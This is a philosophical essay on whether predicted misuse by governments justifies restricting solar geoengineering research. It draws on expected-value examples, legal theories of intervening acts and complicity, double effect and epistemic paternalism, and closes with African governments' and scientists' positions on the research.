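Some invented values show how much depends on what would happen without the research. In this example, whenever the research goes ahead, the emissions cuts that follow are weak.

| | What governments do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Without research | Cut emissions fully | 0 |
| Without research | Cut emissions weakly | −15 |
| With research | Cut emissions weakly, use geoengineering well | −5 |
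| With research | Cut emissions weakly, misuse geoengineering | −20 |

If m is the probability of misuse, research has an expected value of

−5(1 − m) − 20m = −5 − 15m.

Research is always worse than a baseline of 0, even if nobody would misuse it. It is better than a baseline of −15 when −5 − 15m > −15, so when m, the probability of misuse, is below 2/3. Two people could agree on how likely misuse is and still disagree about the research because one of them expects full emissions cuts without it.

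Most people would give both baselines some probability. If p is the chance of full cuts without research, then doing without it is worth −15(1 − p), and research is better when

m + p < 2/3.

If the chance of full cuts is 10%, research is worth doing as long as the chance of misuse is below about 57%. If the chance of misuse is 2/3 or more, no research is worth doing. With emissions still so high, a high chance of full cuts is hard to defend, so the realistic baseline is much closer to −15 than to 0.

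The table is also unfair to research because it gives full cuts no chance if research goes ahead. This is the special pessimism that Clark wants critics to justify. If full cuts are worth 0 with or without research, and research doesn't change their probability, the limit on m goes back to 2/3, however optimistic or pessimistic we are about emissions. The critics' hopes about clean energy count against research only if research *reduces* the chance of full cuts.

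Research might not have to reduce the chance of full cuts by much to be the worse option. Suppose there is a 20% chance of full cuts without research and a 50% chance of misuse if the cuts are weak. Forgoing research is then worth 0.8 × −15 = −12. Research is worth slightly more, 0.9 × −12.5 = −11.25, if it halves the chance of full cuts to 10%, but slightly less, −12.5, if it removes that chance altogether.

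How bad misuse would be also matters. If its value were −40, because it included a war over spraying or a severe termination shock, research would beat the baseline of −15 only if the chance of misuse were below 2/7, or about 29%. So a critic who thinks misuse would be catastrophic can be pessimistic about emissions and still oppose research without contradiction.

### Non-ideal theory

Expected values leave out questions of justice. Someone might think a policy is wrong if no decent world would adopt it, even if it is the best one available. *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory* (Morrow and Svoboda 2016) examines this using political philosophy's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theory describes how a just society would act. Such a society would have started cutting emissions long ago, so it would probably not need geoengineering. Non-ideal theory is about what to do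 when people have acted unjustly and may continue to.

Some acts, such as punishing a criminal or defending a victim, would have no place in a world where everyone always behaved well and knew that everyone else did too. A perfect society wouldn't have a police force, but that is no reason to object to having one in ours. Morrow and Svoboda conclude that we can't reject geoengineering merely because it would have no place in an ideal world.

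They think that even in a bad world, a policy must meet four conditions. It must be politically feasible, reduce some injustice, and serve justice better than any feasible alternative. It must also not do wrongs out of proportion to the good it achieves, as a government would if it imprisoned a whole group because one member had attacked outsiders.

Solar geoengineering has trouble meeting these conditions together. It is feasible largely because a powerful state or a small coalition could do it without everyone's consent. But such a coalition would exclude many of the people affected and would probably choose the climate that suited its own members. Giving everyone a say would be fairer, but agreement would then be almost as hard to reach as it is on emissions. Stopping raises a similar conflict. The longer the spraying continues, the harder it is to justify, yet ending it safely requires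 emissions cuts that governments may neglect once the spraying has made climate change less painful.

Morrow and Svoboda conclude that non-ideal theory gives only weak support to high-impact methods such as aerosol injection, and stronger support to removing carbon dioxide from the air, provided the costs fall and the methods work. They still want research on both to continue, along with study of the politics and ethics.

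Clark's demand for consistency also creates some difficulty for them. They assume that governments would use geoengineering only alongside emissions cuts and adaptation, which is generous given that they start from the failure of those same governments to act justly. Without this assumption, their support for deployment would be even weaker. Their support for research would suffer less, since studies of how spraying affects rainfall could also help countries that wanted to object to it.

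### Who can use the prediction as an excuse

Even an accurate prediction of wrongdoing is a poor excuse for the people it describes. Clark says that a fossil-fuel executive can't coherently plan on the assumption that fossil-fuel executives will keep acting wrongly, because her own decisions help make it true and she can stop acting wrongly herself. Clark warns her readers, who are mostly well educated and relatively powerful, against making the same mistake.

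She draws here on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's "interpersonal test" for policy arguments, in which we imagine different people presenting an argument to different listeners. If the argument fails to justify the policy when certain people present it, it does not fully justify the policy. Hamilton's argument about oil companies fits this test because a company that has blocked emissions cuts can't cite the lack of them as a reason for research.

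People who had no part in the failure to cut emissions can still rely on the prediction that it will continue. The test only prevents those responsible from treating their own conduct as fixed. Morrow and Svoboda reach a similar conclusion by arguing that whether an alternative is feasible depends partly on how much effort its supporters ought to put into it. A government can therefore be to blame for choosing an unjust policy when it could have achieved a better one by trying harder. Political resistance to emissions cuts is an especially bad excuse when it comes from the wrongdoers.

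Even so, people are sometimes right to plan around their own failings. Schwenkler and Bierson's *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* discusses two examples from the philosopher Stephen White. In one, you know that you will probably say something cruel if you phone your mother on Mother's Day, so you send a card instead, which seems sensible. In the other, Pierre plainly acts wrongly. He is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he reveals the secret now, when he can gain something from it.

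White explains the difference by saying that we may not take advantage of our own expected wrongdoing to get benefits we would otherwise have to give up. Schwenkler and Bierson think Pierre's duty to his friend rules out such reasons, no matter whose weakness they come from. They object that White's account sometimes lets us consider other people's faults but not our own. A coward deciding whether to become a firefighter should consider her cowardice just as she would another applicant's.

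The two explanations agree about most cases of climate policy. A government that expects to miss its emissions targets, and funds research to protect the people its failure will hurt, acts like the person who sends the card, and it still owes those people the emissions cuts. It acts like Pierre if it funds the research to avoid the cost of those cuts.

A government might also refuse research on the grounds that it would itself misuse the results. This is a respectable reason if ministers honestly fear what their successors would do and cannot restrain them. It is a much worse reason if the ministers are predicting their own behaviour, since they could decide now not to misuse the results. People in other countries would still have to take the danger seriously, because they have no such control over those ministers.

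## Who is responsible when others misuse research

A scientist may agree that some government will probably misuse her findings and still think that the government, not she, is responsible for the misuse. The people who would misuse them are adults who could choose otherwise, and she has only published a paper. Defenders of the third premise of the predicted-misuse argument therefore have to explain why what others would do gives her a reason to hold back.

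A scientist could have a reason to restrict her research because others would misuse it, even if she would not be to blame for the misuse. If a thief takes a rifle from an unlocked shed and shoots someone, we may put all the blame for the death on the thief, but the owner still had a reason to lock the shed. The scientist's reason is stronger, though, if she would share responsibility for the misuse.

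### Hart and Honoré on later free choices

Lawyers use the term *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, for a later act that cuts off an earlier person's responsibility. In the standard account, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave in 1959, a second person's intervention normally relieves the first person of responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two are not acting together. In 2007 the House of Lords relied on this account to clear a man of manslaughter. He had handed a syringe of heroin to another man, who injected himself and died.

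Hart and Honoré did not deny that the first person contributes to the outcome. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry that shares its title with their book, gives the example of a burglary that brings a police officer to a house, where he steals the owner's wallet. Without the burglar, the officer would not have been there. But people who ask what caused a loss look for something abnormal, and a police officer's theft explains the missing wallet much better than the burglary does. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the two main principles in Hart and Honoré's account, which concern abnormality and choice.

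By this reasoning, if a government sprays aerosols knowing that they will ruin a neighbour's harvests, the government has caused the ruin, not the modellers whose work it used. But the modellers may still share responsibility. The lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended Hart and Honoré's account, said that the last person to choose freely is responsible along with his accomplices. Someone who sells a gun to a killer, knowing what it is for, can therefore be guilty as an accomplice even if the killer alone caused the death.

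Judges also apply the account unevenly. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses a case in which a police officer fired at a gunman and killed the hostage he was using as a shield. The officer's choice was free enough to make the police liable for negligence in a civil court, yet the gunman remained criminally responsible for the death. The article argues instead for a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: the more predictable a later act is, whether voluntary or not, the less it relieves the earlier person of responsibility. On this test, strong evidence for the first premise, that others will probably respond wrongly, also weakens the scientist's excuse.

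Feinberg adds a qualification that helps her. If a slight push is enough to make someone act, we explain the act mainly by that person's own character. A minister who was already looking for a reason to keep coal plants open needed only a slight push from the scientists.

### Gewirth on the intervening action

The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a similar view in 1981. In his example (described in Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights*, 2022), terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought Abrams must refuse and would not be responsible for the deaths that followed.

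He relies on what he calls the principle of the intervening action. The principle applies when one person's act or omission leads to harm only through someone else's later action. It removes the first person's moral responsibility if the second person knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. This would cover much of the misuse that opponents of geoengineering research fear.

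But the principle excuses too much. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, supposes that the terrorists ask Abrams only to take off his hat, and he refuses because he likes wearing it. The principle would still clear him of any responsibility for the destroyed city. Other teaching notes from Pomona College consider limiting the principle to cases that involve rights, but raise the question of why anyone should trust it there if it gives the wrong answer elsewhere.

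Even if Gewirth is right that the principle permits Abrams to refuse to do something terrible, the scientist needs a different kind of defence. She would be using the principle to justify continuing work that she could stop.

### The knife seller

Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to kill his brother that evening and asks for a sharp knife. The shopkeeper sells him one, and the man kills his brother. The man's choice is free, deliberate and informed, but nearly everyone would blame the shopkeeper as well.

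If the man had not told the shopkeeper that he planned to kill someone, the shopkeeper would be blameless for selling him the knife, even though he knows that a few of the knives sold each year are used in murders. If he knew the plan, he would deserve less blame for selling the man a sandwich than a knife, because a sandwich would help the man get through the day but would not help him kill in particular. He would deserve more blame if he also advised the man where to strike. Refusing would have cost him only one sale, but if the man had been threatening the shopkeeper's daughter, we would probably excuse him.

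The buyer would bear less of the responsibility, and the shopkeeper more, if the buyer were a small child or severely deluded. *Causation in the Law* describes a British case in which young offenders on an official outing to the seaside vandalised some yachts. Because they were young, the damage was rather predictable, and their own choice was less of a barrier to holding the government department responsible. Similarly, a government that misreads an unclear result in good faith is less responsible for the outcome than one that understands the danger and ignores it.

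Most scientists know less about how their work will be misused than a shopkeeper who hears that a customer is planning a murder, but more than a shopkeeper who hears nothing. No minister has announced that he will use a rainfall study to starve a neighbouring country, but opponents of risky research predict more than occasional misuse.

### What makes someone complicit

The shopkeeper who knew of the plan is complicit in the murder, which means he shares responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. According to Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), a person is complicit only if her act contributed causally to the wrong, or at least could have, and she knew this or was in a position to know it. She need not want the wrong to happen. Her share of the blame depends partly on how bad the wrong is and how essential her help was.

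In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases complicity on taking part in a shared project. Hundreds of bombers attacked Dresden in February 1945, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz still holds the crews accountable, because each airman intentionally did his part in the joint attack.

For Kutz, an engineer who joins a military programme to disrupt another country's rainfall is complicit even if she is one of a thousand people working on it. A modeller who publishes a rainfall study shares no project with a dictator who reads it ten years later. Under Lepora and Goodin's approach, the modeller may still be complicit, depending on how much the study helped him and what she could have known. Their approach also deals more easily with the shopkeeper, who may only want a sale, while Kutz's works better for large projects in which everyone is dispensable.

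Lepora and Goodin think it can be right to be complicit. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid workers in the refugee camps knew that some of their supplies were going to the killers, but leaving would have meant abandoning everyone else. A researcher might similarly accept some complicity in misuse because her work will protect many more people than it harms.

### George the chemist

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is a common defence of risky work. Bernard Williams examined a strong version of it in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and can't find a job. He has small children, and his wife's work is putting the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but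 the older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without him and that, if he refuses, the post will certainly go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously.

Utilitarians should tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly if he took it. Williams objects that utilitarians hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so what George must do depends on how eager a stranger is to develop weapons. Williams thinks it is an attack on George's integrity to ask him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome.

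Williams accepts that it may sometimes be right to do harm to prevent others from doing more. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to free the rest if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, but that the answer is less obvious than utilitarians suppose.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, is more sympathetic to the older chemist's reasoning. If a charity worker would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. He applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer at an oil company does no extra damage if her replacement would have caused the same emissions, so she may do more good by taking the job and donating much of her salary. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories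 for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill grants that George may have a reason to refuse, but points out that many people choosing a career lack his deep commitment against the work.

George's case depends on how likely the rival is to take the post if he refuses. Suppose George's work would do 60 units of harm and the rival's would do 100. If George refused, the rival would take the post with probability q, and otherwise it would stay empty. Accepting does less expected harm only if 60 < 100q, so q has to be above 0.6. In Williams's story, q is 1. Real scientists are rarely that certain, and those who want the job have a motive to overestimate q.

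Most people who use this defence also plan to work as hard as anyone else would. If George and his rival would each do 100 units of harm, and q is the chance that the rival would take the job if George refused, then accepting it adds 100(1 − q) units of expected harm. The added harm approaches zero as q approaches 1, but accepting never reduces the expected harm. By the same reasoning, a scientist who says that others would soon have made her discovery can't take full credit for the lives it saves.

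The defence that others would do the same anyway sometimes rests on a factual mistake. Politicians say that oppressive governments would get weapons elsewhere, but Christensen argues in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that the sales do harm these governments' victims. The philosopher Thomas Douglas gives an example from science in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). In January 2012, bird flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on making the virus more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted about a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas thinks delays of months or years could give governments time to prepare new rules or defences.

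Thomas Douglas also suggests that a scientist may have a reason not to join a group that wrongly makes misuse possible, even if her own part makes no difference. This is close to Kutz's view, and it would give George a reason to refuse the job regardless of how zealous his rival is.

### What scientists should foresee

Some scientists deny that the uses of their work are their concern. Thomas Douglas quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin, who said that the use and misuse of knowledge is "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". The philosopher Heather Douglas rejects this view in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and a negligent one overlooks a risk that she should have noticed. If scientists left others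 to think about the consequences, those people would have to oversee the research closely, and scientists would lose much of their freedom.

This duty covers only what a competent scientist could foresee. James Chadwick could not reasonably have foreseen the atomic bomb when he discovered the neutron in 1932, but a physicist studying uranium in 1940 could have. Researchers who study aerosol injection are more like the physicist in 1940, because critics have published warnings about the misuse of geoengineering since the 1990s.

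Thomas Douglas considers whether scientists could leave the assessment of misuse to regulators, much as lawyers argue for their clients and leave fairness to the courts. He thinks this could be efficient, because experts in security and ethics could assess whole fields at once. But it works only if regulators actually assess misuse. Ethics committees usually check how researchers will carry out a study and ignore what others might do with the results. The same is largely true of ARIA's conditions for outdoor geoengineering experiments. Researchers therefore can't assume that someone else has considered misuse.

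### A modeller, an engineer and a funder

A climate modeller who studies the monsoon can foresee that some politicians may misuse her results, but usually not which ones or how. Countries at risk from someone else's spraying could use the same results to protect themselves. Her position is fairly close to that of the shopkeeper who knows only that some knives are used in murders. It would be much worse if a government hired her to find the pattern of spraying that best suited its own farmers, whatever happened to farmers elsewhere.

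An engineer who builds a system for releasing sulfur from aircraft gives more specific help, and few other people may be able to provide it. She can find out who her client is and what the client plans to do, but choosing a trustworthy client does not prevent later misuse by others. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* imagines someone who designs a weapon because an aggressor is about to destroy her country. Her reason is good, but the design will still exist after the war, when others can use it to do unjustifiable harm. Others could also misuse the design of a sulfur-release system, although only a rich government or company could afford to use it on a large scale.

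The managers of a funding agency do none of the research, yet they may bear more responsibility than the modeller. They see many projects at once and can ask security experts for advice. They also lose little by turning down an engineering project and funding a modelling study instead. "Someone else will do it" is a weak excuse for a large funder. Another modeller could perhaps replace a junior one within weeks, but Britain's funding would be much harder to replace.

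### Double effect, and doing versus allowing harm

Researchers' share of responsibility also depends on how wrong the later spraying would be. Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. Many also accept the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to intend harm, as a goal or a means, than to foresee it as a side effect of pursuing something good. Under the doctrine, a harmful side effect is excusable only if the good is important enough to justify it.

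In *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?*, David Morrow applied the distinctions between doing and allowing harm, and between intending and foreseeing an effect, to solar geoengineering. According to Holstein's *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens* (2015), Morrow argued that people who engineer the climate actively do harm, which is worse than allowing climate change to do it. He also argued that they intend to change the climate, whereas people who burn fossil fuels only foresee the change. Holstein takes Morrow to conclude that these considerations make geoengineering harder to justify but don't rule it out.

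Holstein objects that Morrow overlooks emissions cuts, which could reduce the harm at much lower risk. Morrow's contrast also fits a large emitter less well than a small island state, because a large emitter that refuses to spray is allowing harm that its own emissions help cause.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a country that both emits carbon dioxide and sprays aerosols could be less to blame for droughts caused by the spraying than for comparable damage from its emissions. Suppose it sprays to protect people from an urgent danger, with strong evidence that the benefits will outweigh the harms. It intends neither the droughts nor the damage from its emissions, but the damage from its emissions is much more certain, and many of those emissions come from luxuries.

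The country wanted cooling, and the spraying would have served that purpose just as well without a drought. This answers critics who may say that the country intended the drought because it aimed to change the climate and a drought is a change in the climate. A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the country means well. Double effect does much less to justify spraying by a government that wants to keep selling oil and doesn't care who loses their rain.

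A researcher who foresees misuse but hopes it won't happen does not intend it. Under the doctrine of double effect, she still has to show that the good her work will do justifies the risk, which is the same comparison as in the second premise.

### Responsibility for withholding research

If scientists can share responsibility for harm that their research makes possible, they may also share it for harm that would have been prevented by research they chose not to do. A utilitarian will accept this. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Bernard Williams asks how far a utilitarian must go in looking for harms to prevent, but leaves the question open. Most people think the duty to prevent harm has limits. It would be absurd, for example, to blame every climate scientist who chose to study ocean currents instead of aerosols.

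Suppressing a result is harder to defend. Suppose modellers discover that a pattern of spraying would probably cause a famine, but keep quiet because they fear that any publication will make spraying seem normal. A frightened government then uses that pattern. The modellers foresaw the danger and could easily have given a specific warning. They would not clearly be excused under Hart and Honoré's account, because the government's decision was free and deliberate but not informed. Gewirth's principle also requires the later person to know the relevant circumstances. People who keep a government ignorant therefore have a weaker case for holding it solely responsible.

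If nobody does the research, nobody can say whose lives it would have saved. A scientist who declines to take part withholds only her own work, but legislators who ban the research also stop others who want to do it, including some who hope to protect their own countries. Someone who holds back a swimmer about to rescue a drowning child takes on more responsibility than someone who walks past. Even if he honestly believes the swimmer would make things worse, he needs good evidence for it.

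## Whether withholding research is paternalistic

Supporters of geoengineering research often call a ban on it paternalistic, because those who impose it have decided that everyone else can't be trusted with the facts. If they are right, a ban may wrong people even when it prevents harm. The fourth premise of the predicted-misuse argument, that withholding research does not itself wrong those kept uninformed, would then be in doubt.

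### Goldman's juries

Unlike ordinary paternalism, which limits people's actions for their own good, epistemic paternalism limits what they can learn. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991. *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value* recounts one of his clearest examples, from American criminal trials. A judge may stop jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes, even when these are relevant, because jurors tend to give them too much weight. The judge expects the jury to reach a more accurate verdict without this information. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* summarises Goldman's idea as the practice of controlling communication and putting one's own judgement in place of the audience's, to improve what the audience believes.

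In 2013, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defined a practice as epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's inquiry, nobody consults that person, and the purpose is to improve what that person believes or knows. The judge's ruling fits this definition because the jurors can't look up the defendant's record, nobody asks them whether they mind, and the aim is for them to get the case right.

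In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson thinks that consulting someone is not enough to avoid paternalism. If I ask whether I may interfere, you say no, and I interfere anyway, I have consulted you but still treated you paternalistically, so she would require the person's consent. She also thinks the interference has to be intentional and probably significant, because everyone withholds evidence from nearly everyone else all the time by not mentioning it.

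Jackson finds the motive harder to specify. Even the judge in Goldman's example cares about the jurors' beliefs mainly because accurate ones help convict the guilty and free the innocent. If the motive must be purely epistemic, that example may not count as epistemic paternalism, and hardly any cases exist outside the classroom. Opponents of geoengineering research can therefore be charged with epistemic paternalism only if the definition allows mixed motives, since nobody wants to stop the research just to make voters' beliefs more accurate.

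### Ministers, voters and people not yet born

Suppose scientists discover that spraying would work fairly well, and hide this from the government because they expect ministers to drop their emissions targets. They have interfered with the ministers' inquiry without their consent. But they did it to protect the people the ministers would harm, so they have not been paternalistic towards the ministers. Hiding the finding would be closer to paternalism if they were trying to save the ministers from misreading a noisy temperature record and wasting their own country's money. A parliament that bans the research for fear of its own weakness is a different case because it has consented to the restriction, like a smoker who throws away her cigarettes.

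Voters have a better case that withholding research is paternalistic. A legislature that bans research has consulted them only indirectly, through elections, and a foundation that quietly withdraws its money has not consulted them at all. Neither has consulted anyone abroad. Opponents who fear that geoengineering will make the public relax about emissions want to protect poorer people and future generations, but many also want to save voters themselves from a mistake that would leave them in a hotter world, and that second motive is paternalistic.

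Nobody can consult people who do not exist yet, so failing to consult them is little evidence of paternalism. It is also doubtful that leaving a later generation without aerosol research interferes with it, since it can do its own. But it would start late, which could matter a great deal if it needed an answer within five years. Most opponents of the research want to protect future people from reckless governments. Gardiner's worry about marring evils could supply a more paternalistic motive, which is to deny future people the option so that they never have to live with having used it.

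In *Young Activists Call for Total Ban on Solar Geoengineering*, Usrof et al. (2024) write as people who grew up with climate change and call any use of solar geoengineering a betrayal of young people and future generations. They can give up any claim they have to the research, so a ban would not be paternalistic towards them, but they can't give up that claim for others their age who would rather know.

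### Protecting somebody else

Opponents of risky research have a good reply to the charge of paternalism. If a woman has left a violent husband and her sister refuses to tell him where she lives, the sister is keeping the truth from him without his consent. This isn't paternalism, because she is not doing it for his sake, and he has no right to complain. Restricting research to stop a government from ruining its neighbour's harvests looks much the same.

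The reply shows that withholding knowledge isn't paternalistic towards the people who would misuse it. But a ban on rainfall modelling keeps the results from everybody, including the neighbouring country whose harvests are at risk, whereas the sister keeps the address only from the husband. If that country's government would rather have the results and accept the risk, opponents who block the research to protect the country are overriding its judgement for its own good. They are being paternalistic towards the potential victim, as the sister would be if she also cut off the woman's telephone in case the husband rang.

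A country may also lose useful knowledge so that a different country will be safer. That isn't paternalism, but the first country can still object that it is losing out for someone else's protection and may not have agreed to. So the fourth premise can fail without any paternalism, and some paternalism doesn't necessarily defeat it, since most people accept that judges keep some evidence from juries.

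### Disrespect and the limits of expertise

Being told you can't be trusted with a finding is insulting whatever the motive, but how insulting depends on the grounds. A bank can fairly refuse a loan to someone who has defaulted twice, and it is similarly fair to distrust governments that have missed their own emissions targets. The public as a whole has no such record. Some people expect news of geoengineering to weaken their neighbours' support for emissions cuts but not their own. Judging by the few experiments, they are probably wrong about their neighbours.

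Joshi (2025) reviews similar findings from American politics in *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers*. Partisans tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents' views are, and the people most involved in persuading others are more likely to make this mistake. People who are keen to control what the public hears about a contested subject may well be among those more likely to make it.

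Goldman required the person who controls the evidence to be an expert. Joshi uses a detective story to argue that expertise in one field is often not enough. Mustard knows that Wadsworth committed a murder. He conceals from Peacock that Scarlett was seen leaving the house, because Peacock is prejudiced against Scarlett and would make too much of it. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder, but she misses Scarlett's involvement in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. She knew things about Scarlett that Mustard didn't, and would have discovered the involvement if she had also known about the sighting. Joshi calls such a loss an epistemic spillover. If an innocent person is then convicted of the fraud, Mustard is partly to blame.

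A climatologist who suppressed a study of African rainfall to keep European voters worried about emissions could be in Mustard's position. She might be right about the voters but not know how an irrigation engineer in Kenya would have used the study. Joshi accepts that withholding evidence is less risky when an expert can predict that the effects will stay within her own field. That exception might cover the design of a spray nozzle, which has little use beyond spraying.

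### Who is entitled to decide

A scientist may choose her own research, a foundation may choose how to spend its money, and a legislature may set rules for its own territory. None of them has authority over what the rest of the world may learn, so critics of a broad restriction can fairly complain about rule by unelected experts.

The same complaint applies to the people who go ahead with the research. Unelected philanthropies and private investors have supplied most of the money for solar geoengineering. The Iceland meeting that Heatmap described was closed to the public.

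In *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, Marion Hourdequin makes a related criticism of Horton and Keith. She argues that justice depends on who takes part in the decision and whose point of view is recognized, as well as on who benefits, and that people therefore need to settle how to govern the research from the start. Her argument counts equally against a ban that rich countries impose on behalf of the poor without asking them.

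Withholding research would do the most harm to the people most exposed to warming. Clark notes that safe deployment within five to fifteen years would require far more research, especially on the countries that climate change will hit hardest. In *Geoengineering alone won't save Africa from deadly heat*, Davison (2026) reports that a study led by the University of Cape Town found that aerosol injection could substantially lower Africa's temperatures but would not be enough to protect the continent from heat stress. An African government could use that finding to argue for spraying, or to argue against treating it as a replacement for emissions cuts and adaptation. Without such studies, it would have to rely on what the governments and companies promoting the technology chose to tell it.

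### Research not done, hidden or slanted

People ordinarily have no claim to research that was never done. Scientists could study many things that would help somebody, and a government that spends its research money on malaria vaccines does not wrong the people who would have liked it to fund aerosol research.

People who create a danger are an exception. A company that sells a drug owes its customers safety tests, and it can't excuse itself by saying it never looked. Large emitters might similarly owe the people they endanger research into possible remedies, although they owe them emissions cuts first. That duty would fall on the emitters and wouldn't give anyone the right to make a particular scientist do the work.

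People who want to do the research themselves have a more direct complaint against a ban, because it stops them from learning what they want to know. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Why I Support a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering Technologies* agrees with researchers that banning deployment means we can't learn whether it might work, but answers that a ban on cloning people for their organs leaves us ignorant too. We accept that ignorance because the experiments would be monstrous. The comparison has some force against a full-scale trial of aerosol injection, which could also do serious harm before anyone learned much from it, but none against a computer model.

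Hiding a finished result is harder to justify, because people who could have used it may go on planning as though there were nothing to find. Withholding it can still be right when publishing would mainly draw an attacker's attention to a weapon.

Selective presentation is usually worse than silence. Suppose modellers run twenty simulations, the monsoon weakens badly in three, and they publish only those three. Readers who know they have been told nothing can stay cautious or look elsewhere, but readers of the three published runs will believe they have the evidence and be confident of something the full set doesn't support. Jackson counts sharing some facts while purposely leaving others out as a form of manipulation. Supporters of research can do this too, by publishing only the seventeen reassuring runs.

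### Keith and Mill on openness

David Keith argued in Project Syndicate in 2019 that refusing to study geoengineering could increase the danger of misuse. He thinks it very likely that fossil-fuel interests will eventually use talk of geoengineering to fight limits on emissions. But environmentalists have fought those interests for decades with some success, and he expects the talk to sway, at worst, some people in the disengaged middle. Meanwhile, a climate catastrophe before mid-century could lead some governments to consider spraying. If researchers and diplomats have avoided the subject until then, those governments will decide in a hurry, in private and without good evidence.

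Keith's remedy is an international programme, open to inspection by anyone, in which some teams design ways to deploy the technology and others look for how those could go wrong. He admits that the few existing researchers are mostly white men from Europe and America, like himself, and may be suffering from groupthink. He thought the programme could greatly improve understanding within a decade for far less than 0.1% of what the world spends on cutting emissions.

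Keith's argument is convincing about open research, but it doesn't support private work whose results belong to investors. He also assumes that governments in a crisis would use the evidence. In the simulated negotiations that ARIA funded, governments often ignored the experts, although the studies also suggested that independent international evidence and trusted voices could help. Keith contrasts open research with ignorance, but a government could also refuse to fund research and still debate the subject in public.

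John Stuart Mill made the classic case for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be mistaken about it. The opinion may be true or contain part of the truth, and even if it is false, people who never have to defend the truth forget why they believe it. An opponent of aerosol research can answer that she isn't calling the findings false and only fears what people will do with them. Mill anticipated this reply, saying that an opinion's usefulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs as much discussion as its truth. So opponents should have to defend their predictions of misuse in public, which many of them already do.

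Mill's argument protects people who wish to think, publish and argue, but it gives nobody a right to public money, so it falls short of what supporters of research want. He also held that actions can't be as free as opinions, which leaves the release of sulfur dioxide outside his argument. He accepted limits on speech too. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may not say it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Publishing the best way to disrupt a monsoon while two neighbouring countries prepared for war might resemble the speech to the mob, while an ordinary rainfall study is much more like the newspaper article.

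Mill also assumed an audience that discussion can improve. Kitcher's case against some research on group differences depends on society being too prejudiced to improve in this way. Mill thought whole peoples were unready for liberty. He worked for the East India Company for most of his life and defended despotism over "barbarians" if it was meant to improve them. His example is a reason to be suspicious when people in powerful countries decide who is ready for which knowledge.

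### African governments and African scientists

African governments have taken one of the firmest positions against solar geoengineering. In July 2025 the continent's environment ministers met in Nairobi, with delegates from 53 countries attending, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 July 2025* (2025). The ministers reaffirmed their "unequivocal rejection" of aerosol injection and other forms of solar geoengineering, and called for an international agreement not to use them. But they did not call for a ban on research, funding or patents, according to SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM*.

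Aarti Gupta, who helped start the academic campaign for a non-use agreement, told SRM360 that close to sixty countries in the global South have now spoken out against solar geoengineering. The American law professor Edward Parson gave the ministers' declaration less weight because only one of its 63 resolutions covered the subject, the wording repeated what a few campaign groups had said for years, and two of those groups had celebrated the statements nearly two weeks before the ministers finalised them. This is some evidence of the groups' influence. But the ministers had made a similar statement in 2023, and African governments held to it in the UN negotiations that followed, so it looks like a settled policy. Parson's claim that African governments have not yet given the subject serious attention also risks showing them the disrespect that supporters of research complain about, especially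 coming from an American.

Josh Horton adds that in those negotiations the African countries rejected any arrangement for sharing information that relied on the World Meteorological Organization or on submissions from governments more favourable to the technology. They seem to have objected partly to who would control the knowledge.

Many African scientists want to continue researching solar radiation modification (SRM). When researchers met in Cape Town in May 2025, a campaign alliance issued a press release, "Africa is Not A Laboratory", accusing African research initiatives of facilitating "neo-colonial experimentation", MyJoyOnline reported. In a statement published by the Degrees Initiative, the scientists replied that the alliance had erased their work and misrepresented their intentions. Klutse and Abiodun, in *SRM Research in Africa Is Not Neo‑Colonial Experimentation*, argue that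 calls to halt the research belittle Africans' existing contributions and make it harder for them to take part later. In September 2025, Abiodun and two colleagues urged Africa to lead both the research and its governance, according to the Degrees Initiative's *African scientists call for the continent to lead on SRM research* (2025).

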